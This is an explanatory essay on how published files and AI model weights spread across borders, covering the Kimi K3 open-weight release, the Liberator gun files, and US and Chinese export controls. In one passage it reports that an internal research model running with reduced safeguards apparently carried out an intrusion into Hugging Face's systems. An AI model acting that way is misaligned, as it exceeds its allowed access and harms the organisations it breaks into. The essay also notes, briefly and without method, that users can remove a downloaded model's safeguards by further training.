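# Why information published in one country becomes available everywhere, and what this means for controlling dual-use AI

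## What does it mean for published information to be available everywhere?

When someone publishes a file or a scientific finding in one country, people in other countries can usually get a copy, whatever their own laws say. Governments have faced this problem with encryption software and weapons research, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download. Much of this information is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and harmful or military purposes. For example, a program that finds security flaws helps both engineers trying to repair them and intruders trying to exploit them. A government that wants to keep such a program from certain people has to work out what it can still do after someone abroad has published it.

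People often say that published information is "available everywhere". This can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

1. A copy exists outside the country of publication.
2. A particular person there can find the copy.
3. That person can run it, if it is software, or follow it, if it is a set of instructions.
4. That person can cause some effect in the world with it.

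The claim that published information is available everywhere is strongest when it means only that copies exist everywhere. It gets weaker as "available" comes to include finding a copy, using it, and carrying out the task it is meant for. One upload to a popular website nearly guarantees copies abroad, and finding one takes a search engine and some idea of what to look for. Running or following it may take equipment and skill that few people have, and the task itself may also require raw materials or a way into the computers someone wants to attack. How much weaker the claim gets depends on the item. Anyone with a copy of a small encryption program can run it on a home computer, whereas a laboratory protocol can be in a public journal for decades and still be too difficult for most people who try it.

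Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of when developers should publish AI models, writes the gap between having and using as a delay. After a release, an actor *i* (an attacker, say, or a group of defenders) has effective use of the capability from the time

min(*T*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

where *T*ᵢ is the time the actor needs to get an equivalent by some other route, such as theft or a rival's product, and *ℓ*ᵢ is the time between publication and the moment the actor has the published model working. To call a model available everywhere on the day of its release is to set *ℓ*ᵢ at zero for everybody. Commey does so in the baseline, for simplicity, and then lets attackers and defenders have different delays. Which side has the shorter one turns out to matter for whether immediate release is the better policy.

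### Why files spread differently from goods

A state that wants to keep a machine tool from a foreign army can monitor the factory that makes it, the ships that carry it, and the warehouse stock, which falls by one when a tool leaves. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage for an inspector to notice. A website's logs may record the first download, but not the copies that the downloader then makes.

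Commey draws this contrast between AI models and the cheap drones of the war in Ukraine. The models are "non-rival, globally copyable, and hard to recall", while drones need production, logistics, operators and maintenance. (Non-rival is the economist's word for something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others.)

The contrast also explains why the claim gets weaker further down the list. Having a copy abroad requires only information, but running a large program or following a recipe also requires chips, electricity, materials or trained people. These are all scarce, and a state can license, count or seize some of them. If a state keeps any control after publication, it is probably through these inputs.

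### Terms for models and for control

Here, information is publicly available when anyone can obtain it without the holder's permission, whether the holder published it or somebody leaked it. For AI, this information is mostly model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and the product of a very resource-intensive training process. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. They can also train it further and so remove the developer's safeguards.

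An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The term is narrower than "open-source", because many developers who publish weights withhold their training data or parts of their code. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can monitor what users ask, refuse some requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so it stops being one when enough newer models surpass it.

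Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons. They are one form of legal control, which covers whatever a state's rules forbid or license. Practical control is what a state or a company can prevent.

Private licences, like state rules, can easily prohibit a use without any practical means of preventing it. Özcan and colleagues cite the American company Meta, whose licence terms for its open-weight models explicitly ruled out military use. The models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway, and Meta could not disable the copies.

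### One release followed through: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered hosted access immediately. It published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which made it the largest open-weight model up to then. In its announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI described the model as near the frontier but acknowledged that it still trailed the two strongest closed models of the time.

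Copies of Kimi K3 existed abroad almost immediately. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) noted on the day of release that the file takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. By 28 July there were at least four complete copies in Canada, which a cloud company had downloaded onto four machines in about half an hour, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

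K3 was almost as easy to find. On release day the developers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, published a guide with a ready-made command that starts K3 by name. A more obscure model could go unnoticed for a long time on Hugging Face, which already held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count.

Running K3, however, requires a lot of hardware. The model consists largely of 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it does relatively little calculation per token for its size. But the next token may need a different 16, so all the experts have to be in memory. To run at a reasonable speed, they have to be in the fast memory attached to AI chips (accelerators). Moonshot AI recommends linking at least 64 of these chips.

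That figure is a recommendation for serving the model efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a configuration for a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. The model barely fits on the Nvidia server, and running it on Nvidia's B200 chips takes at least sixteen. So the minimum is one top-end data-centre machine, which is still far more than a household or a small clinic is likely to own. Commey writes that for people without such equipment, a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable".

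Someone who has K3 running and wants to break into a company's network still has to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid detection. Defenders also have several steps, since a patch that a model writes protects nobody until someone has tested it and users have installed it. Commey argues that standard test scores measure only the first step in either process.

This last gap may be less secure than the hardware gap, though, because a capable model can do some of the work itself. Commey describes an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, disclosed in July 2026, that OpenAI's investigation attributed mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The incident involved an unreleased model in a test that went wrong, so it is weak evidence about K3. But it does show that the step from running a model to causing an effect with it can be smaller than the list of four suggests.

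### What renting and smaller models change

Few people have a machine that can run K3, but many more can afford to rent one for an hour. The day after the weights appeared, Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, at a total of $64 an hour. Hyperstack says setting up the model from scratch takes about 52 minutes and costs about $55, with the download accounting for most of both. Runpod, another rental company, got K3 working on a single machine with eight B300 chips.

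Hyperstack's set-up was slow, producing 5.8 tokens a second for a single user, where vLLM measured 118 on sixteen much newer chips. With four requests at once, the total rose to 14 tokens a second, or roughly $1,270 per million tokens. Moonshot AI charges $15 for a million output tokens from its hosted version. A busier cluster would narrow the difference, and Hyperstack chose a cheap configuration over a fast one. Its numbers also come from a single test by a company that rents out chips, and they are based on the price of spare capacity, which the company can take back at any time. Still, they suggest that K3 is cheap to try on rented chips but expensive to run steadily, since the same cluster would cost about $560,000 for a year.

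Most people who would pay that much more than the hosted price probably have a reason to keep their requests away from any provider. They include hospitals with confidential records and people whose requests a provider would refuse. Even they depend on a supplier. Hyperstack requires an account and billing details, and the state where a rental company operates could make it check who its customers are.

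Everyone else can use a hosted copy, which needs no special hardware. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot AI's own prices. Publication therefore widens hosted access too, because a user turned away by one provider can try another. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have a combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. A large cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply. Moonshot AI would have to discover that a private user had broken the licence on a home machine before it could enforce it.

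The model can also be compressed. *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that compresses open-weight models, offers copies that store each number less precisely. The smallest takes up 594 gigabytes and needs about 610 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end workstation can provide. Its first choice for the next token matches the original's about 79% of the time, compared with about 90% for a larger, 861-gigabyte copy. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since two different words may both be suitable, and agreement on single tokens is only a rough guide to how well a compressed copy would handle a long piece of work. Compressed copies are weaker than K3, by an amount that probably varies with the task.

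People can also wait for a smaller model that does the same job. Epoch AI, a research group, found in data up to August 2025 that the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. If the pattern holds, hardware will only temporarily limit who can run a model with any given level of ability, although K3's own file will still need as much memory in 2030 as it does now.

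### The question for AI policy

A Chinese company released K3 under Chinese rules, and no other government had a say in whether its weights became public. Özcan and colleagues describe the same situation among companies, where one developer can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another freely publishes an equivalent one. Commey observes that American chip export controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, and that China's rules for AI services give the Chinese government no power to recall copies held abroad.

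Once one country permits a model's release, other governments can no longer decide whether copies exist. They may still have some say over who gets the chips to run it, the terms on which companies rent out those chips or host the model, what their own citizens and firms may lawfully do with it, and how well the likely targets of misuse prepare. These measures all concern running the model or the effects of using it, but they have different drawbacks and different chances of working.

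## How does one release reach every country, and can it be undone?

Different people carry out each step in a file's spread, so an order against one of them leaves the rest free to continue. The publisher first uploads the file to its own website or to a hosting company. A government with power over the publisher or the host can make them delete it, but by then other machines may have copied it. Web archives save pages automatically, and mirrors (servers that duplicate another site to share its traffic) automatically fetch new files. An identifiable organisation usually runs each archive or mirror, so a government that knows about a copy can at least ask the organisation to remove it.

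Peer-to-peer sharing is harder to stop. BitTorrent, a widely used system, splits a file into pieces, and each person who downloads the file passes pieces on to others. A site such as The Pirate Bay holds only a listing that helps these people's computers find each other. If a court closes the listing, the file stays on the users' disks and anybody can post a new listing elsewhere. But a file becomes unavailable when nobody with a complete copy is online, and unpopular files disappear this way without government action.

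People also repost files in countries where the takedown order has no force. An American agency can fine a company in Texas, but it usually needs a foreign government's help to act against a host abroad, and that government may see nothing illegal in the file.

Modified copies are also harder to block. Platforms often recognise a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a filter for the original misses an edited copy. People routinely modify AI models. The compressed copies of Kimi K3 have different hashes from Moonshot AI's own file, and so does any version that a user has trained further. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards during such training, so a modified copy can be more dangerous than the one a government tried to remove.

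### The most permissive country

None of this starts until somebody publishes, and for that one permissive country is enough. Suppose that developers in *n* countries hold similar models, and that each government independently permits publication with probability *p*. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one permits it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 40, this is about 87%. Even if every government refuses nineteen times out of twenty, a model will probably still be released.

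Governments read the same risk assessments and often copy each other, so their decisions are not independent. If all forty followed one leader, they would all permit or all refuse, and the chance that at least one permits a release would fall to 5%. But dependence can also raise that chance. When one country bans a kind of model, its developers may move to a neighbour, which then has more to gain from permitting it. In the extreme case, every release would be permitted somewhere, and the chance would be 100% even though each country still permitted only one release in twenty.

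Countries also differ in how strict they are. If 39 countries would each permit a release with probability 1%, and one would permit it with probability 80%, the chance of a release somewhere is 86%. If the 39 cautious countries sign an agreement never to permit it, the chance falls only to 80%. If the permissive country instead adopts the others' standards, the chance falls to 33%. An agreement between states can therefore reduce the chance of a release a lot, but mainly by including the countries most likely to permit one. The same is true of agreements between companies.

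### The unilateralist's curse

The sum above takes *p* as given. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how harmful releases can happen even if everyone who holds the information means well. They imagine *N* agents, any of whom could take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous finding. Each agent will take it only if it seems to do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, *V\**, so each agent works from an estimate, *V\** + *d*, where *d* is a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. Then an agent mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one with probability

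*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)

and the chance that at least one of the *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, as with the countries.

Say the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. The agents are unselfish and their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic agent decides for all of them, and the highest of twenty estimates is usually well above the true value. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, where the bidder who overrates the prize most tends to win it and pay too much.

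Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should be less willing to act alone, and they describe several ways to do this. The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although they often still disagree afterwards, and sharing the evidence is sometimes dangerous in itself. If they cannot talk, each can ask what the step would be worth if all the others had judged it harmful, because one agent's decision makes a difference only in that case. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally common, an agent in a group of two should act only if it estimates the step's value at above 0.54, and an agent in a group of four only if it estimates the value at above 1. The agents can also keep their own opinions but let something else decide what they do, for example the law or a majority vote.

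Scientists have shown collective restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Deferring to national law works less well for anything that crosses borders because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, the nation most optimistic about the release then decides for everyone. Requiring every nation's consent would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic nation would decide.

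*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this result depends on agents naively following their own impressions. Suppose fifteen people could each publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each judges it correctly 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. If they all consider that their choice matters only when the others stay silent, each person with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. By the essay's formulas, a harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, and a beneficial one stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would still do much better, with an error rate below 2%.

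Another LessWrong essay, *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, objects on historical grounds that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that those who defied it have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents on the Vietnam War, as a possible example. They reply that the curse may still have been real in such cases, but offset an even stronger bias towards obedience. The essay makes an exception for weapons technology, but argues that the harms there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

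Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already deal with most cases. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the rest of the world's objections. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three. The model also leaves out self-interest. A company that gains money or prestige from a release may publish even after estimating the harm correctly, so there are probably more harmful releases than honest mistakes alone would produce.

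### The arithmetic of recall

A similar multiplication applies to taking a file back, because every copy has to be deleted. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and a government has a 99% chance of deleting each one. The chance that it deletes them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. On average ten copies survive, and people can replace the other 990 from any one of them. For an even chance of removing every copy, the government would need about a 99.93% chance of deleting each one.

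This calculation also assumes that the removal of each copy is independent of the others. If a single cloud company holds all 1,000 copies, one order may remove them all, and the chance of removing every copy is 99%. If one copy is in a country that ignores the order, the chance is zero. Acting quickly helps a great deal, because the chance is 97% when only three copies exist. But even a government that acts within minutes has to know that there are no other copies.

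Developers can try to limit copies of a model by making people sign terms before they download its weights. This lets developers vet each user once, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and possible remedies. But they have little control over what those users pass on, as Meta found in 2023 when its LLaMA model leaked.

Acting before release is therefore most likely to work. But the US government's voluntary safety review of new AI models apparently excludes open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

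### The Liberator files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small Texas group that Cody Wilson had founded to promote access to guns, put the design files for a plastic pistol online. The US government wanted them withdrawn. The group had spent eight months producing the single-shot gun, called the Liberator, and made its parts on an $8,000 3D printer from eBay. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times within days, according to the BBC's *Downloads for 3D-printed Liberator gun reach 100,000*. Most of the downloads were in the United States, followed by Spain, Brazil, Germany and the UK.

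The files were hosted abroad from the beginning. According to a news report in Slashdot's *Printable Gun Downloads Top 100k In 2 Days, Thanks to Kim Dotcom* (2013), they were on Mega, Dotcom's file-hosting company, which operated from New Zealand. Someone had also uploaded them to The Pirate Bay, where they became the most popular item in its 3D-printing category.

On 8 May, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed that the group might have broken the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them. The Department considered it an export to post such data where foreigners could download it. It told the group to remove the files from public access until the Department had ruled on them. Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet* reported that Wilson replied that this "might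 be an impossible standard" but that the group would clear its own servers. The site went offline on 9 May, according to NPR's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013).

According to Lawfare, the Department took nearly two years to rule that six of the original files were subject to ITAR. In 2015 the group sued, arguing among other things that the Department was violating its right to free speech. It also asked the courts to let it publish during the case.

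Judge Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, writing for two of three appeal judges, refused to let the group post new files temporarily. The original files were still on The Pirate Bay and similar sites three years after the group had taken them down. Davis reasoned that wrongly keeping new files offline would violate the group's rights for a limited time, but files wrongly allowed online "would remain online essentially forever", so a temporary permission would in effect be permanent. Judge Jones dissented, partly because many of the files were already widely available. Her argument is strong for the Liberator but weaker for files that the group had not yet posted, which included instructions for milling metal rifle parts.

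In April 2018 the federal government changed its position and agreed to a settlement that allowed the group to publish, and eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop this, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). The State Department later issued a rule removing the files from its munitions list, and 22 states and the District won an injunction against it. An appeals court lifted that injunction in April 2021 (*State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, opinion by Judge Nelson). Control of the files passed to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security dates the end of the injunction to 26 May 2021. The states had argued that this transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, by the gun-control group Everytown.

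New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened to sue Defense Distributed in July 2018. The group took its files offline and, for a few months, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a manufacturer's registration or licence. The group has published online again since 2020, but it now excludes visitors from outside the United States and those in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

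The group's challenge to New Jersey failed on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the constitutional protection of speech can cover computer code, but only where using the code involves expressing or communicating ideas. The group had told the court too little about its files for the judges to decide whether they qualified. It appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court asked New Jersey for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. In early December the Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case. The litigation does not cover the copies that other people put on The Pirate Bay.

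### Do takedowns draw attention to a file?

Critics often say that takedowns backfire. This is usually called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

The Liberator is weak evidence either way. The files passed 100,000 downloads before the site went offline, so the removal cannot explain that early interest, which probably came from publicity around the launch. International Business Times' *Blueprints for Liberator, World’s First 3D Printed Gun, Downloaded 100,000 Times* reported 540,000 visitors to the group's site in two days and nearly three million views of its video. In her 2016 dissent, Judge Jones put the downloads at "hundreds of thousands". Some of these may have come after the letter, which also made the news, but she gave no dates. A proper test would compare downloads before and after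 8 May on the sites that kept the file. However, International Business Times pointed out that nobody could know how far the files had spread once they were on The Pirate Bay.

The letter had a much clearer effect on files that Defense Distributed had not yet published. The group posted no new files between May 2013 and the court's decision in September 2016, although it had more ready and had said it would publish them as soon as it could. People abroad could still download the Liberator in 2016, but pirate sites did not have the group's unpublished milling instructions.

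Removing a file may also reduce its use by making it slower or more awkward to get, which probably matters more for large AI models than for gun designs. If an American court made Hugging Face delete Kimi K3, people could still look for the weights on a Chinese repository or get them from each other. The 1.56-terabyte download would take about 35 hours at a steady 100 megabits per second. That would put off some casual users, but not a company or government that wanted the model. Removal would make little difference for models small enough to fit on a USB drive.

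## What does the law still control after publication?

American export law mostly stops controlling information once it is public, as do many other countries' laws. Requiring a licence to email a file to a foreign company achieves little if the company can already download it. But the exemption has limits, and other kinds of law still apply. An English court can forbid a newspaper from printing a story that Americans have already read, and a scientist who publishes in breach of a contract may face penalties.

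### The exclusion for published information

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, are the main American controls on dual-use exports. They cover goods, software and "technology", which here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, puts unclassified technology or software outside the regulations once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material counts as published if it is available in libraries, at open conferences, through subscriptions that anyone can buy or on public websites. A manuscript that an author sends to a journal's reviewers also counts, if the author intends to make it public on acceptance.

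Publishing generally doesn't require the Bureau's permission. A company can put software on a public website without a licence, even if it would need one to send the same software to a single customer abroad. The State Department interpreted its separate weapons regulations more strictly when it told Defense Distributed that posting the Liberator files was itself an export.

The exclusion for published information covers only unclassified material, so posting a classified document does not lift the controls on it. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless the corresponding source code meets separate conditions. The Commerce Department also still controls files for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, if someone posts them online ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. The department can therefore keep a published file under legal control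 when it wants to. The gun exception lets it act against an American who posts such a file, though not against copies abroad.

For AI models, the words "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" matter most. A model probably still counts as published if its licence limits how people use it, as Kimi K3's does for large hosting companies. But a developer has not published a model if it gives the weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to share the file.

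The wording does not require the publisher to be the owner. An official Q&A in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covers a scientist whose Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. If the scientist publishes without clearance, the EAR do not apply, but there may be administrative, civil or criminal penalties under other laws. By the same reasoning, a thief who posts a company's software could go to prison, but the EAR would not restrict the software's export. That applies an old example about research papers to a very different case, and the Bureau might resist it for something as valuable as a frontier model.

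The EAR also control some of what people do with public information. Americans need a licence to support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, even if everything they contribute comes from public sources.

Many of the items on the American list come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, including the US but not China, agree on common lists of dual-use goods and technology. The lists have no legal force in a member country until it writes them into its own law. Global Affairs Canada's version exempts technology "in the public domain", along with basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Here, "in the public domain" means available without restrictions on passing it on, so a textbook still in copyright qualifies.

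The arrangement also exempts public-domain software. Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains that governments consider whether they could effectively control an item's export when deciding whether to list it, and attributes the open-source exemption to this. Governments have therefore left public software off the list at least partly because they could not enforce a control on it, so the exemption does not mean that they consider it harmless.

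### When foreigners already sell the same thing

American law has a similar principle, called foreign availability, for unpublished items that buyers can get from another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lets a company ask the Bureau to lift a national-security control or approve a licence it has refused. The evidence has to show that a foreign item is of comparable quality, that the destination country can actually get it, that the supplier is outside American jurisdiction, and that there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

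For a country that the US regards as a security concern, "enough" means the amount that meets its military needs. Measuring quantity makes sense for machine tools, because a foreign factory that makes ten a year can't replace an American one that makes a thousand. But one copy of a file is enough for everybody, so a dispute over software would mostly concern quality. The Bureau compares quality by function, technical approach, performance and any other attribute relevant to the reason for the control. Lawyers could dispute at length whether Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models by these criteria.

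If the Secretary of Commerce finds that foreign availability exists, the licence requirement ends or the company gets its licence, unless the President decides that national security requires the control. A President who keeps the control must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply, so the control depends on persuading the most permissive of them.

In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its controls on a type of plasma etching equipment, which chip factories use to cut patterns into silicon, after an assessment found foreign availability. But in December 2024 it added controls on certain etching tools for advanced chips. A government can stop controlling older equipment and still control its successor. It can do the same with AI models as long as nobody has published the successor.

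The foreign availability procedure is out of date. It still rests on the Export Administration Act, a Cold War law that Congress replaced in 2018, and its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now American allies. It also excludes encryption items that moved from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996. Congress did state in the new law that controls by one country are generally less effective for items widely available abroad. Foreign availability is probably more important today as a principle than as a procedure that companies use.

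Congress wrote the principle into a law on satellite pictures of Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 allows the government to license American companies to collect or sell such pictures only if they are no more detailed than what is available from commercial sources. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which licenses private imaging satellites, bases the limit on what foreign companies readily and consistently sell. For many years the limit was two metres, so each pixel covered a square of ground two metres across. In 2020 the agency lowered it to 0.4 metres because foreign companies were selling pictures that sharp.

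Under the amendment, the most permissive foreign seller in effect decides how much detail an American company may offer, but American sellers have to wait for an agency to notice what foreign sellers offer. French satellites were already taking pictures with half-metre pixels by about 2012, eight years before NOAA changed its limit. During a delay like that, the rule may cost domestic companies sales without hiding much from a determined buyer.

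### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department applied both principles to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control specifically for model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

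The Bureau chose this figure partly because weights of models below it were already stored around the world and foreign sources offered similar ones, so controlling them "would be ineffective". The Bureau would presume against licensing the weights of models above the figure for most countries, and in favour of licensing them for eighteen listed allies and partners. It wanted to be strict because even one diversion would be hard to contain.

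The control did not apply to open weights, meaning the weights of any model "published" in the sense of section 734.7, whatever its size. So a company with a powerful closed model would have needed a licence to send the weights to a hospital in Brazil, and would probably have been refused, but it could have posted them publicly without a licence.

The Bureau justified this by saying that, in January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open weights to small companies, safety researchers and people working on cyber defence outweighed the risks "for now", and it promised to keep monitoring those risks.

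The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Let *N* be the number of operations it takes to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model then needed a licence only if its training took at least

max(10²⁶, *N*)

operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's note on the rule, observes that this lets the threshold "float upwards" with each stronger open release. Suppose a company published a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match. Every closed model trained with fewer than that would have come off the control list, including models that needed a licence the day before.

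Users could also train a published model further and keep the result private. The rule left such a version uncontrolled if the extra training took no more than

max(2 × 10²⁵, 0.25*N*)

operations. In the same example that would be 10²⁶, so somebody could have added as much training as the rule's original threshold and still needed no licence.

The publisher did not have to be American. If the rule had been in force when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the release could have loosened the controls on American companies' models. The Bureau argued that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free. This argument is mostly persuasive, but the exemption compared models by their average score on common benchmarks. A closed model with a lower average may still be much better at one dangerous task, such as designing a toxin, and someone who cared about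 that task would have a reason to steal it.

The Bureau acknowledged that the 10²⁶ figure was only a proxy for ability and offered to consider better measures. *N* would have been even harder to determine, because better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given score. Companies could ask the Bureau whether a model was exempt, or decide for themselves using its guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

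Accounts of the rule's status differ because Commerce stopped enforcing it eighteen months before repealing it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, the congressional auditor, noted in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce was "announcing" the rescission in one version of the press release and "initiating" it in another. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not.

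The US export control on model weights ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule that contained it and stated that Commerce had never enforced that rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the new rule keeps a few of the old provisions on chips but removes the control-list entry for model weights.

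So the United States no longer has a standing control specifically for model weights, open or closed, but it can still act against particular models. In June 2026 it issued an abrupt export-control order covering Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

### Open weights in the American review and the Chinese draft

That voluntary review, in which government testers evaluate the cyber capabilities of new models before release, also leaves out open weights. The White House decided not to publish the framework, but people who knew its contents told reporters that it covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons: anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a safety review would achieve little, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones.

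The first reason is weak, because a review of cyber capabilities can test what a model does without its safeguards. The result would also be more useful for an open model, since nobody can recall the model after release. The second reason is about industrial policy and would apply even if the review worked perfectly. Under the Diffusion Rule's logic, published models were exempt because it was too late to control them. That logic does not apply to the review, which happens before release, when control is still possible.

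China has drafted controls that treat old and new releases differently. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, that the draft would, for example, prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It would also require a licence for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.

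The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. A new open-source release of a restricted technology would count as an export, but the developer would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they filed. The ministry told reporters that it wanted to encourage open source.

For now the practical difference from the American approach is small, because an automatic licence doesn't prevent anyone from publishing. But the Chinese government would have a legal checkpoint at publication, which the EAR do not generally give the US government. China could later make the licence discretionary for the strongest models without writing a new law. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased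 ones. If a later version of the catalogue restricted open releases, it would affect other countries more than most American rules could, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

The ministry would also update the catalogue as technology changes. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript published by ifeng, the ministry's spokesperson promises to remove technologies promptly once they are no longer advanced. The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register before sending them abroad.

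### Secrets that are already out

Courts face the same problem when asked to protect a secret that is already public abroad. The best-known case concerns *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5. In 1986 the British government won temporary injunctions against two newspapers, the Observer and the Guardian, that had reported some of his allegations. A publisher brought the book out in the United States in July 1987, and travellers could freely bring copies back to Britain. On 30 July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still voted three to two to keep the injunctions.

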